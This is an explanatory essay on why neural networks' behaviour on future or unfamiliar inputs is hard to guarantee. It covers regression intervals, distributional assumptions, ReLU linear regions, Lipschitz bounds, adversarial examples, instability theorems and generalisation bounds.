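# Why the behaviour of neural networks under future conditions is hard to guarantee

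## What does a statistical guarantee promise, and what must it assume?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a computer sets by fitting the function to examples. Such networks recognise objects in camera images, read medical scans, forecast the weather and produce text. Engineers can measure how often a network errs on examples they already have, but they usually want to know how it will behave on future inputs, under conditions that may differ from those of the past. Statisticians have long answered such questions with guarantees, which are statements about unseen data that hold with a stated probability if certain assumptions are true. Linear regression has the simplest such guarantee, and it is a useful standard of comparison because all of its assumptions are explicit.

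### The prediction interval for a straight line

Linear regression fits a straight line to pairs of measurements, an input x and a response y. The usual model is

y = β₀ + β₁x + ε,

where β₀ and β₁ are unknown constants and ε is a random error. The errors are independent of one another, follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero, and have the same variance at every x. These are distributional assumptions, that is, stated restrictions on the probabilities with which a situation produces its data. Penn State's *SLR Estimation & Prediction*, a set of course notes, abbreviates the conditions as LINE: linearity, independent errors, normal errors, equal error variances.

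Under this model, a 95% prediction interval for a new response at the input x₀ is

ŷ₀ ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/Sxx).

Here ŷ₀ is the height of the fitted line at x₀, n is the number of observations, x̄ is the mean of their inputs, Sxx is the sum of the squared distances of those inputs from x̄, and s is the estimated standard deviation of the errors. The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom and is a little larger than 1.96 because s is an estimate. Under the square root, the 1 accounts for the scatter of the new response, 1/n for uncertainty about the height of the line, and the last term for uncertainty about its slope, which matters more as x₀ moves away from x̄. The 95% means that if someone repeatedly collected a fresh data set and a fresh response at x₀, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the corresponding response.

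Two measurements at each of the inputs 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, up to 9.5, give n = 20, x̄ = 5 and Sxx = 165. Suppose s = 1. The t value for 18 degrees of freedom is 2.101, so the half-width of the interval at x₀ = 5 is 2.101 × √1.05, or about 2.15. At x₀ = 15, well beyond the last observation, the half-width is 2.101 × √(1 + 0.05 + 100/165), or about 2.70, which is only a quarter wider.

The interval at x = 15 is so narrow because the model assumes that the same line and the same error distribution continue there. None of the 20 observations bears on x = 15 except through that assumption. Suppose the fitted line is ŷ = 2 + x, which gives an interval of 17 ± 2.70 at x₀ = 15, but the true mean response follows this line only up to x = 10 and then stays at 12. The data would look the same as if the line continued. Yet a new response at x = 15 would scatter around 12 with a standard deviation of 1, and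 it would fall inside the interval about 1% of the time instead of 95%.

In an experiment described in Penn State's *Extrapolation*, researchers counted bacterial colonies on plates with urine concentrations between 0 and 5.80 ml per plate, fitted a line, and predicted 34.8 colonies at 11.60 ml. When they tested that concentration, they found about 15.1. For this reason, the course notes say to use the interval formula only within the range of the observed inputs, which they call the scope of the model.

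Even inside that range, an average is easier to guarantee than a single case. In Penn State's example of skin cancer mortality against latitude, the 95% interval for the average rate across all locations at 40 degrees north runs from 144.6 to 155.6 deaths per 10 million people. For a single location at that latitude, it runs from 111.2 to 188.9. More data can shrink the width of the interval for the average towards zero, but individual locations will still vary around that average. With a large sample, the interval for the average also works when the errors are far from normal, but the interval for a single new response depends strongly on normality.

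Checking a statistical model's assumptions is harder than it sounds. Leo Breiman simulated a regression problem in seven dimensions with a controlled amount of curvature, and standard tests of fit did not reject a linear model until the curvature was extreme. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) used this and similar cases to argue that conclusions from a fitted model are about the model's mechanism and may be wrong about nature's. The regression interval's guarantee therefore depends on assumptions that users often cannot easily verify.

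### What a neural network computes

A neural network replaces the straight line with a far more flexible function, built in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms several weighted sums of them, adds a constant to each sum, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to each result. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The results become the input of the next layer, and the last layer usually consists of weighted sums alone. In the notation of Hartmann and Richter (2023), in *Transgressing the boundaries*, a network with two layers is

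f(x) = A₂ σ(A₁x + b₁) + b₂,

where σ is the nonlinear function, the matrices A₁ and A₂ hold the weights, and b₁ and b₂ hold the constants. Deeper networks repeat the pattern. Without σ the layers would collapse into a single weighted sum, and the network would be a linear regression again.

A tiny example is f(x) = 2 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 10). This function rises from 2 to 12 as x goes from 0 to 10, then stays flat, just like the true mean response in the example above. Without the last term, it would keep rising. The two versions agree on every input from 0.5 to 9.5. Practical networks have millions or billions of weights, and with enough weights a network can approximate practically any continuous function.

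Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss function, which measures how far a prediction is from the correct answer, for instance by the squared difference between them. The procedure, called stochastic gradient descent, starts from random weights. The computer calculates the loss on a small random batch of examples, works out how a slight change in each weight would alter that loss, and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this with another batch, often millions of times.

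Engineers use training data to set a neural network's weights. They keep other examples, the test data, out of training and use them only to measure the finished network's error. Deployment data are the inputs the network receives in use, often without correct answers.

### What connects past data to future data

Without an assumption linking these data sets, a measurement on one would provide no information about another. *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) sets out the standard assumption that each example is drawn independently from the same unchanging distribution P, which describes how likely different inputs and correct answers are. Such examples are called independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. P can have any shape, and nobody needs to know what it is.

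Whether the i.i.d. assumption is reasonable depends on how the data were collected. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf accept it for images of handwritten digits from many different writers, but not for drug discovery. Laboratory tests are expensive and chemists choose carefully which compounds to test, so the compounds with known properties are not a random sample of all compounds.

The framework gives "how good is this network?" an exact meaning. The risk of a function f is its expected loss over the distribution,

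R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

where ℓ is the loss and (X, Y) is a random input from P with its correct answer. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is simply the error rate. Nobody can calculate it, because P is unknown. The empirical risk is the average loss on a sample of n examples:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

On the training data, this figure tends to be too low because training adjusts the weights to reduce it. On a fresh i.i.d. test sample, it is an unbiased estimate of the risk, and there are mathematical bounds on how far the two are likely to differ.

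Some guarantees assume only that the data are exchangeable, which is a weaker condition than i.i.d. A sequence of examples is exchangeable if its joint probability is the same in any order. Every i.i.d. sequence is exchangeable, but so are some sequences that are not independent, such as names drawn from a hat without replacement, where each draw changes what remains. Suppose an engineer records a network's errors on 19 test examples and then a twentieth example arrives. If all 20 are exchangeable, each is equally likely to have the largest error, so the chance that the newest error exceeds all the others is at most 1 in 20, whatever the distribution of the errors.

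Statisticians call such a guarantee distribution-free. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) explains that this means the guarantee requires no assumptions about the shape of the distribution, such as a parametric model or smoothness. It still requires past and future examples to be exchangeable.

How engineers choose test data determines how well a test can reveal the effects of changing conditions. Breiman describes two projects for the US Environmental Protection Agency. In one, the team wanted to detect chlorine in chemical compounds and randomly split 30,000 compounds into 25,000 for training and 5,000 for testing. A random split makes the two groups exchangeable by construction. In the other, the team wanted to predict ozone levels in Los Angeles, so it trained on the first five years of records and tested on the last two. The test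 therefore included any changes that had occurred since the training period. A random split of all seven years would have hidden those changes by spreading them evenly across both groups.

### In what sense a network makes no distributional assumptions

A parametric model assumes that the distribution belongs to a family described by a fixed, finite list of numbers. In linear regression, β₀, β₁ and the error variance fully determine how y depends on x. Nonparametric methods do not fix the shape of that dependence in advance, and let it become more complex as data accumulate. Practitioners often call neural networks nonparametric and say that they require no distributional assumptions. The label is a little odd, since any given network has a finite list of weights. But the weights are not assumed to describe how the data are produced, and there are enough of them to fit almost any pattern.

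Breiman made much the same distinction between data models, which specify a random mechanism, and algorithmic models such as neural networks, which treat the mechanism as unknown and are judged by predictive accuracy. Breiman found a single assumption in the theory of algorithmic models, that the data are i.i.d. draws from an unknown distribution P. So the user of a network need not assume anything about the shape of P, but still relies on P staying the same.

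Even the freedom about shape has limits. One of them lies in the training loss. Berzal (2025), in *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions*, derives the connection. If y = f(x) + ε, with independent normal errors of constant variance σ², the negative logarithm of the probability of the data is

(n/2) log(2πσ²) + (1/(2σ²)) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))².

Only the sum of squares depends on f, so minimising squared error selects the function that makes the data most probable if the errors follow the normal distribution assumed in linear regression. Minimising absolute error does the same for errors that follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails.

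People can train a network with squared error without assuming that the errors are normal. Berzal also shows that the prediction with the smallest expected squared error at a given x is the mean of y at that x, whatever distribution the errors have, so someone who only wants to estimate that mean does not need to assume one. They do need to assume normal errors if they turn the network's typical error into a band of plus or minus two standard deviations and call it a 95% interval. *Layer Adaptive Node Selection in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) presents its model as nonparametric regression and leaves the form of the function open, but it assumes independent, normal errors with constant variance. In *Generalized linear neural network models*, a post on a statistics blog, Bob recommends the same approach for regression models in general, replacing the linear part with a network and otherwise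 proceeding as before. A reader asked how the uncertainty of a deep network behaves outside the range of the data, and Bob had no answer.

Many functions fit any finite set of examples, and a network's architecture and learning algorithm make some of them more likely to be learned than others. Researchers call these tendencies inductive biases, and *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) traces them to the same two sources. Some are hard restrictions. A convolutional network, a common design for images, applies the same weights at every position, which builds in the assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears. Others are preferences that the data can override. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) gives the example of a high-order polynomial with heavier penalties on its higher terms, which fits a straight line when that is adequate and a curve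 only when the data require it. Some bias of this kind is unavoidable. No learning algorithm works well for every distribution, so a network that predicts well does so partly because its biases match the problem.

Outside the data, these biases determine how a network extrapolates, as the linearity assumption does in regression. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, trained ReLU networks on curved functions and examined their predictions beyond the training range. Along any direction leading away from the origin, the predictions almost immediately became close to linear, and a straight line fitted to them accounted for more than 99% of their variation. Xu and colleagues proved the effect for two-layer networks under idealised training and observed it in deeper ones. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, caution that the theorem covers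 only ReLU and does not automatically extend to the smoother activation functions that many networks use.

A ReLU network and a linear regression may both continue in a straight line beyond the data. The regression user states that assumption explicitly, along with a distribution for the errors, and can ask a subject expert whether it is plausible at x = 15. The network's straight line is a by-product of its design and training, and it comes with no uncertainty interval.

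### Three questions about future error

Suppose a network that reads road signs gives wrong answers on 1% of a large test set. Every error is on an image taken at night, though the network's owners don't know this. Night images make up 2% of the test set, and the network misreads half of them.

The test result gives a good estimate of the risk under P, which is how often the network will err, on average, if conditions stay the same. We can estimate this risk at 1% without knowing the shape of P or understanding how the network works.

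The 1% figure does not carry over to the loss ℓ(f(x₀), y₀) at a particular input x₀. The error rate is 50% among night images and zero among daytime images. On any one image, a fixed network is either right or wrong, and it gives the same answer every time. Linear regression can give an interval at each x₀ only because it assumes linearity and constant variance, which relate the response there to all the other observations. A network's owners have usually made no assumption that would do this. Hartmann and Richter count it among the main dangers of deep learning in risk-sensitive uses that researchers often state the aim of generalising to unseen data in terms of averages, which support no firm statement about unexpected events.

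Suppose the owners move their vehicles to routes where 60% of the images come from night driving. The network's error rate rises to 0.6 × 50%, or 30%. Its weights and its answer to each image are the same as before, but the error rate is now an average over the distribution Q instead of P. In other kinds of distribution shift, the correct answers change as well. Without an assumption about how Q relates to P, the old test result sets no upper limit on the new error rate.

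A good answer to one of these questions doesn't imply a good answer to another, so each needs its own evidence. The Royal Statistical Society's *AI is Statistics* (2026) makes a similar separation in its recommendations to the British government. It calls for every high-stakes deployment to include an explicit evaluation of whether the system is operating on data similar to its training data, and clear evidence of performance under distribution shift. For public-sector deployments, it also recommends publishing evidence of performance, including the distributional assumptions behind that evidence.

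## Why does nonlinearity make untested behaviour hard to infer?

In a linear system, a few measurements reveal the response to every possible input. A function f is linear if it obeys the superposition principle: for any inputs u and v and any numbers a and b,

f(au + bv) = a·f(u) + b·f(v).

Suppose a machine has two dials and its output is linear in their settings. If it gives 3 at the setting (1, 0) and 5 at (0, 1), then it must give 2 × 3 + 4 × 5 = 26 at (2, 4), even if nobody has tried that setting. With d inputs, d suitable measurements determine the whole function, or d + 1 if it has a constant term. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, so 150,529 suitable tests would fully determine a linear model that takes such images as input.

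Even with a single ReLU, the effect of changing two inputs together can differ from the sum of their separate effects. The function f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) gives 0 at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), but 1 at (1, 1). An engineer who started at (0, 0) and tested each input separately would conclude that neither has any effect. Similarly, a network can read road signs well in daytime rain and on dry nights but fail on a rainy night.

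An engineer can find out what a network does with a given input by running it. But the network may receive far too many different inputs to test in advance, so the engineer has to infer most of its behaviour from a small sample.

### Linear pieces, and too many of them

A ReLU network keeps some linear structure. Each of its neurons (a weighted sum followed by a ReLU) is either active, passing its sum on, or inactive, giving zero. For a fixed pattern of active neurons, every ReLU multiplies by 1 or 0, so each output of the network is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, write this as f(z) = Vz + a, where V and a depend only on the pattern. The inputs that share a pattern form a region with flat sides.

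*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) gives an example of a network with six neurons in two hidden layers (the layers between input and output). The network computes max(−y, min(0, −x)) from two inputs, x and y. Its neurons divide the input plane into seven regions, and in the region where x > 0 and y > x, the output is −x.

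Within one region, a small number of tests determines the network's behaviour, just as for a linear model, but a network can have too many regions to test them all. With one hidden layer of m neurons and n inputs, where m is no larger than n, there are usually 2ᵐ regions. A layer of 100 neurons that reads a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit has about 1.3 × 10³⁰. In deeper networks, the maximum number of regions grows exponentially with the number of layers.

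Typical networks stay well below that maximum. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved that, under reasonable assumptions about the weights, a network with at least as many neurons as inputs has on average at most (T × neurons)ⁿ/n! regions per unit of volume, where n is the number of inputs and T is a constant. Depth does not appear in this limit. They also counted regions on flat two-dimensional slices through the inputs of digit-reading networks. The count started near half the square of the number of neurons, or about 1,800 for 60 neurons, and changed little during training. That is few enough to inspect, but for whole images n is in the hundreds, and even a typical network has far too many regions to inspect.

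There is probably no general shortcut either. Stargalla and colleagues proved that with two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether a network has more than one region is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a time that grows moderately with the size of the network. Most computer scientists believe none exists. Such results concern the worst case, so a particular network may still be easy to analyse.

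### Two faults that tests can miss

Compare two very small networks:

g(x) = ReLU(x) and h(x) = ReLU(x) − 5·ReLU(x − 1.5).

For every x up to 1.5, the extra term is zero, so g and h are equal. At x = 3, g gives 3, while h gives 3 − 5 × 1.5 = −4.5. Even a million tests at or below 1.5 would not distinguish them. Training on such data would not change the neuron ReLU(x − 1.5), because it outputs zero on every example. A slight change in its weights does not affect the loss, so gradient descent leaves them at their initial values. This is a simple case of underspecification, in which many models fit the data equally well but behave differently elsewhere.

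A fault can also sit between the tests. The function

s(x) = 200·[ReLU(x − 0.50) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.505) + ReLU(x − 0.51)]

is a narrow spike. It rises from 0 at x = 0.50 to 1 at x = 0.505, returns to 0 at x = 0.51, and is zero everywhere else. An engineer who tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 gets eleven zeros. Tests at every hundredth miss it too, because 0.50 and 0.51 are its edges. If future inputs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the spike affects only 1% of them, so the average error is small although the answer at 0.505 is badly wrong. With more inputs, even the coarse grid becomes impractical: testing every tenth in ten dimensions takes 11¹⁰, or about 26 billion, tests.

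Training may rarely produce such a contrived spike. Hanin and Rolnick argue that neurons switch on and off repeatedly only if the network has large or highly coordinated slopes, which seem difficult to learn by gradient descent. But to rule out a spike, an engineer needs a limit on how fast the network's output can change.

### The Lipschitz constant

That limit is the Lipschitz constant, the smallest number K for which

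‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ K·‖u − v‖

holds for all inputs u and v. It is the function's greatest rate of change. In the examples above, it is 1 for g, 4 for h and 200 for the spike.

If K is known, a test at one input also limits the function's values at nearby inputs. Suppose a function is zero at two test points 0.1 apart. Between them, it can be at most K × 0.05 away from zero. If K is 1, that limit is 0.05, so the tests constrain the function tightly. If K is 200, the limit is 10, and the tests hardly constrain it.

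K is hard to find. Virmaux and Scaman (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks. For three layers, even approximating K within any fixed factor is NP-hard, according to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025). Engineers therefore use upper bounds, the simplest of which is the product of the individual layers' greatest rates of change. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, calculated these rates for AlexNet, an early image classifier. The eight values lie between 2.75 and 11, but their product is about 790,000. Although a small product would rule out sudden changes, a large one does not prove that they occur, because the layers may never all amplify the same disturbance as much as they can.

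Such bounds can be far larger than the slopes observed in practice. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, compared the product with the steepest slope they found at sampled images. For ResNet50, a widely used image network, the product was about 40 orders of magnitude larger. In a toy problem with two inputs, they checked a million points across the whole domain. The steepest slope there was 144, close to the 136 they had found at the training points and well below the upper bound of 389. They conclude that the sampled slope is closer than the upper bound to the true maximum. That is plausible for inputs similar to the data, but it is not guaranteed, because sampling can miss steeper slopes. For example, sampling the spike's slope at 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and so on would give an estimated constant of zero.

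Engineers can also force the bound to stay small during training, but the network then performs worse. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, did this with transformers, the design behind most language models. With a bound below 10, a network of 145 million weights predicted the next piece of internet text correctly 21% of the time, against 39.4% for an ordinary network. To match the ordinary network, they had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴. The largest internal value they saw in the matching network on a large batch of text was only 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary one. The matching network was apparently far from its worst case, but a bound that large is useless for inferring behaviour between tests. Robustness certificates do not need one constant that covers every input, because they prove a property only for all inputs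 in a limited region.

### Parnas's argument about software

Engineers relied on smoothness long before neural networks. In 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative, the planned American missile shield, and explained in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* why its software would not be trustworthy. He writes that a system described by continuous functions "can contain no hidden surprises", because small changes in its inputs always cause correspondingly small changes in its outputs. Engineers can analyse such a system mathematically and test that its components stay within their normal range. If a device has only a few separate states, they can test them all. Computer hardware has many states, but it consists largely of copies of small circuits, which engineers can test one by one. Software has an immense number of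 states, little repetition and no continuity, so none of these methods works.

Parnas's conclusion carries over to many neural networks, but because of their steep slopes and many pieces rather than discontinuity. Changes in a network's output are "correspondingly small" in a useful sense only if its Lipschitz constant is small. Continuity does not ensure this, as the spike shows, so a ReLU network fits among the safe systems only on a literal reading. It more closely matches the hybrid systems Parnas describes, such as circuits with a few diodes, which behave continuously within each of a small number of operating states. Each ReLU acts much like an ideal diode, but a network has so many that nobody can go through the states one at a time. A classifier also adds a real discontinuity when it turns its scores into a single label.

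Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, makes a broader argument by comparing large neural networks to a program that multiplies integers by looking up answers in a huge table of unknown origin. If the program passes 120 tests, the tester knows that those 120 answers are right and nothing about the others. Worden argues that the same is true of large networks, because the only theory of how one works is the list of its weights. That is too strong a claim, since a Lipschitz bound extends each test to some neighbourhood of the tested input, however small, and a random sample of tests gives an estimate of average error even for the lookup table. Worden's point does hold for a single untested input outside every such neighbourhood. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) states the missing assumption that safety depends on, which is that responses between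 training examples are a kind of interpolation of the responses at those examples.

### Adversarial examples

Image classifiers often violate this assumption very close to ordinary data. Szegedy and colleagues took correctly classified images and searched for the smallest pixel changes that would produce a chosen wrong label. They succeeded with every image they tried on every network they studied, and the changes were hard to see. For AlexNet, the average change was 0.0065 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Researchers call the altered inputs adversarial examples.

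Random noise does much less harm than adversarial changes. In tests on handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the images barely readable to people, but a network still labelled 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. A randomly chosen test set is therefore very unlikely to reveal this weakness.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that imperceptible changes to an input can fool networks because networks are too linear, not because they are extremely nonlinear. In a linear score w·x, many tiny changes add up when they all push the score in the same direction. If each of the n inputs changes by ε in the direction that raises the score, and the weights have an average size of m, the score rises by εmn. With ε = 0.007, m = 0.01 and the 150,528 inputs of a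 colour image, the rise is about 10.5. If the signs of the changes were random and all the weights had size m, the typical effect would be only εm√n, or about 0.03.

Goodfellow and colleagues attacked networks by treating them as locally linear and changing every pixel's value by ε in whichever direction increased the loss. With ε = 0.25 on handwritten digits, one deep network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A linear classifier misclassified 99.9%. When they included adversarial examples in the deep network's training, its error rate on them fell to 17.9%.

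Linear models can be fragile too, but their fragility is easy to predict. If each input value can change by at most ε, the score can change by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which anyone can calculate without running a test. In a nonlinear network, the slope at one input predicts changes in the score only in the region around that input.

There is also evidence that linearity does not fully explain adversarial examples in neural networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that images and their adversarial versions lie in different linear regions, and that the networks crossed more region boundaries in the adversarial direction than in random ones. More recently, *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) showed in synthetic networks that vulnerability can arise when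 a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so that a change aimed at one disturbs others. ("Superposition" here is unrelated to the principle for linear systems.) *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) attributes the vulnerability to the high dimensionality of the sets of inputs that a network treats as the same thing.

The number of inputs clearly matters. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) found that when the resolution of one image collection rose from 64 to 400, the average squared change per pixel needed for an attack fell by a factor of about 15. It leaves open whether the main cause is high-dimensional geometry, the structure of real data or the networks. Defences have improved, but the National Academies reported in 2025 that accuracy under attack had not risen much above 70% on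 RobustBench, a standard benchmark.

### A theorem on instability

For some problems, instability is provably unavoidable. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2025), in *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, consider functions that give each point of a d-dimensional unit cube the label 0 or 1, with d at least 2. They also consider ReLU networks with a fixed architecture, meaning a fixed number of layers L (at least two) and fixed numbers of neurons N₁, …, N_{L−1} in the hidden layers. They prove that there are infinitely many labelling functions and, for each of these and each ε > 0, infinitely many distributions with the following property. Choose any such architecture, any probability p between 0 and 1, and any positive whole number q. Draw r training points and s validation points independently from the distribution, with

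r + s ≥ C·max{p⁻³, q^(3/2)·[(N₁ + 1)⋯(N_{L−1} + 1)]^(3/2)},

where C is a constant. Then, with probability greater than 1 − p, all of the following hold:

- Some network with the chosen architecture labels every training and validation point correctly. The points are not pathological: distinct points are at least 2δ apart, where δ = (C·max(r, s)/p)⁻⁴, and the true label does not change within δ of any of them.
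- Every network with that architecture, accurate or not, is wrong close to at least q of the points. One perturbation smaller than ε, which alters at most two coordinates, puts the output at least 1/2 away from the correct label near all q of them. Applying a threshold to the output does not help.
- Another ReLU network, with different dimensions, gives the correct label at every point and everywhere within δ of it.

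Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić conclude that training with a fixed architecture cannot remove instability in these problems, and that the size of a stable network must depend on the data. However, they construct the labelling functions and distributions used in their proof, and do not show that the result applies to tasks such as classifying road signs or medical scans.

The amount of data required also seriously limits where the theorem applies. For two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the product in the condition, raised to the power 3/2, is about a million. For ten hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, it is about 10⁴⁵. Unless C is tiny, no real data set is large enough for the theorem to apply to a network of that size. For a fixed architecture, the guaranteed number of points, q, grows only as the two-thirds power of the amount of data, so the guaranteed share shrinks as the data set grows.

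*The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* (Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues, 2023) proves a related theorem about pairs of networks with the same architecture. Both networks in a pair make no errors on the training and test data, but one is stable and the other is not, and their weights can be arbitrarily close. With 10,000 data points, there is a probability above 99.9% that a tiny perturbation will change the unstable network's output on at least 4,800 of them. The construction requires a final step that outputs only 0 or 1, a first hidden layer at least twice as wide as the input, and data that lie exactly on the unstable network's decision boundary. In this extreme case, an engineer cannot tell from a perfect test score which of the two networks they have.

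A small Lipschitz constant is evidence of safety only if the gap between the scores is large in comparison. Dividing all the scores by 1,000 before the final step also divides their Lipschitz constant by 1,000, but every label stays the same.

### Far from the data

A ReLU classifier can be most confident far from any of its training data. Along a straight line away from the origin, the network eventually enters its last linear region, where the gap between two classes' scores normally grows in proportion to distance. With two classes, confidence is usually calculated as 1/(1 + e^(−gap)), which gives 99.3% for a gap of 5 and 99.995% for a gap of 10. Hein and colleagues proved that for almost every direction, the confidence in some class approaches 100%, provided that no two classes have identical weights in that last region. The theorem does not directly apply to images, because it requires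 inputs that can grow without limit and pixel values are bounded.

The straight-line predictions that Xu and colleagues found in ReLU networks are correct if the true function is linear and the training data cover every direction. In an idealised model of training, a network can recover a linear function of d inputs everywhere from 2d suitably chosen examples, almost as few as superposition requires. It can fail to do so if one input never varied during training. Outside the training range, the ReLU networks failed to predict quadratic, cosine and square-root functions accurately.

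Kang and colleagues (2023) report in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that, as inputs become less like the training data, predictions often move towards one constant value. This value is close to the best guess a network could make without seeing the input, which is the average of the training answers if the network was trained with squared error. The finding is compatible with that of Hein and colleagues, which concerns inputs of ever greater magnitude, because an image can become very unfamiliar while its pixels stay between 0 and 1. Reverting to an average is less alarming than growing confidence, but it does not always happen, and the average may be a poor answer.

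None of these patterns holds for all networks. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, how a network extrapolated depended on its activation function. Networks that used the S-shaped function tanh extrapolated well when the true function was also tanh and the training range was wide enough, but they did not extrapolate well when the true function was different.

### Nonlinear laws that predict well

Many physical laws are nonlinear and still give accurate predictions, so nonlinearity alone cannot be what makes prediction difficult. For example, an object dropped in a vacuum falls a distance of ½gt² in time t, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The only unknown number in this formula is g, so someone who knows the formula can estimate g from falls lasting up to 2 seconds and then predict that an object will fall about 490 metres in 10 seconds.

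A ReLU network trained on the same falls might fit them equally well. If its predictions then continued in a straight line with the slope reached at 2 seconds, it would predict a fall of about 177 metres at 10 seconds. The physicist has the same data but also knows the functional form, the type of formula that relates the quantities, and has reason to believe that it still applies at 10 seconds.

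The obstacle is therefore nonlinearity combined with not knowing the functional form of the true relationship. Anyone with the weights can write out the network's own formula, but we lack a reason to think it matches the true relationship where there are no data.

Engineers can sometimes supply that reason. Xu and colleagues found that two-layer networks using squaring instead of ReLU extrapolated quadratic functions well, but four-layer versions did not, because extra layers produce higher powers. They also trained graph neural networks, which process objects and the connections between them, to find shortest paths and to predict how bodies move under gravity. These networks also predicted well outside the training range when the researchers built the appropriate nonlinear operations into the network or its inputs. Finding those operations took knowledge of the problem or an extensive search.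 Nobody has a formula comparable to the law of gravity for recognising a pedestrian or answering a question in English.

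## Which error guarantees survive without assumptions about the distribution?

The simplest guarantee about a neural network comes from its errors on held-out test data. Once the weights are fixed, the losses of 0 or 1 on i.i.d. test examples behave like tosses of a biased coin that shows 1 with probability R(f), the network's risk. Estimating the risk is then the same as estimating the coin's bias, however the network arrives at its answers.

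Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how misleading such a sample can be. For n examples and any t > 0, the probability that the risk exceeds the measured error by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). Setting this probability equal to δ and solving for t gives

R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

with probability at least 1 − δ. For 10,000 test examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is √(2.996/20,000), or about 1.2 percentage points. If the road-sign network described earlier misreads 1% of 10,000 test images, its owners can be 95% confident that its error rate under the same conditions is below 2.2%. Neither the number of weights, nor the Lipschitz constant, nor the shape of P appears in the formula.

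The margin can be even smaller, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for error rates near 50%, where chance variation is greatest. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) instead uses an exact calculation for error counts, which finds the highest error rate at which the probability of seeing so few errors is still at least δ. For 100 errors in 10,000 examples, that rate is about 1.18%.

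The guarantee requires that the network be chosen without using the test data. Suppose a team tests 1,000 versions on the same 10,000 images and keeps the best one, which may have been lucky. The team can allow each version's bound a failure probability of δ/1,000, so that the probability of any bound failing is at most δ. The margin then becomes √(ln(1,000/δ)/(2n)), or about 2.2 points. The guarantee also requires independent examples. If the 10,000 images are 100 almost identical frames from each of 100 drives, the team has only about 100 independent examples, and the margin is about 12 points even for a single network chosen in advance.

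### Bounds computed from the training data

A held-out test uses up labelled examples that could have improved the network, and it does not explain why the network predicts well. Theorists have therefore looked for bounds on a network's error based on its training error. This is difficult because training selects one function from an enormous set by comparing errors on the same data, so the selected function's training error can be much lower than its error on new data.

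The classical solution is uniform convergence. A set of functions H has this property if, for any ε and δ, there is a sample size beyond which

|R(h) − R̂(h)| ≤ ε for every h in H at once,

with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the distribution. The training error of any function in H is then a good estimate of its risk, no matter how the training procedure chose it.

For functions that give each input one of two labels, the property depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. H shatters a group of points if, for every way of labelling them, some function in H produces those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest group that H can shatter. Straight lines that divide a plane into two classes can shatter any three points that are not on one line, but no group of four, so their VC dimension is 3.

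Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that, by a central theorem of the field, a hypothesis class H has uniform convergence if and only if its VC dimension is finite. Their example of the curves sin(αx) shows that counting parameters is an unreliable way to judge VC dimension. The curves have only one parameter, α, but their VC dimension is infinite, because a large α makes the curve oscillate fast enough to match any labels on suitably placed points.

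For large networks, the resulting bounds are usually vacuous. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, cite a bound for ReLU networks that is proportional to depth × width/√n. Consider a network with 5 layers of 1,024 neurons, trained on the 60,000 images of handwritten digits in the MNIST training set. If we ignore the constants, the bound on its error rate is about 2,100%, and it would fall below 100% only with more than 26 million images.

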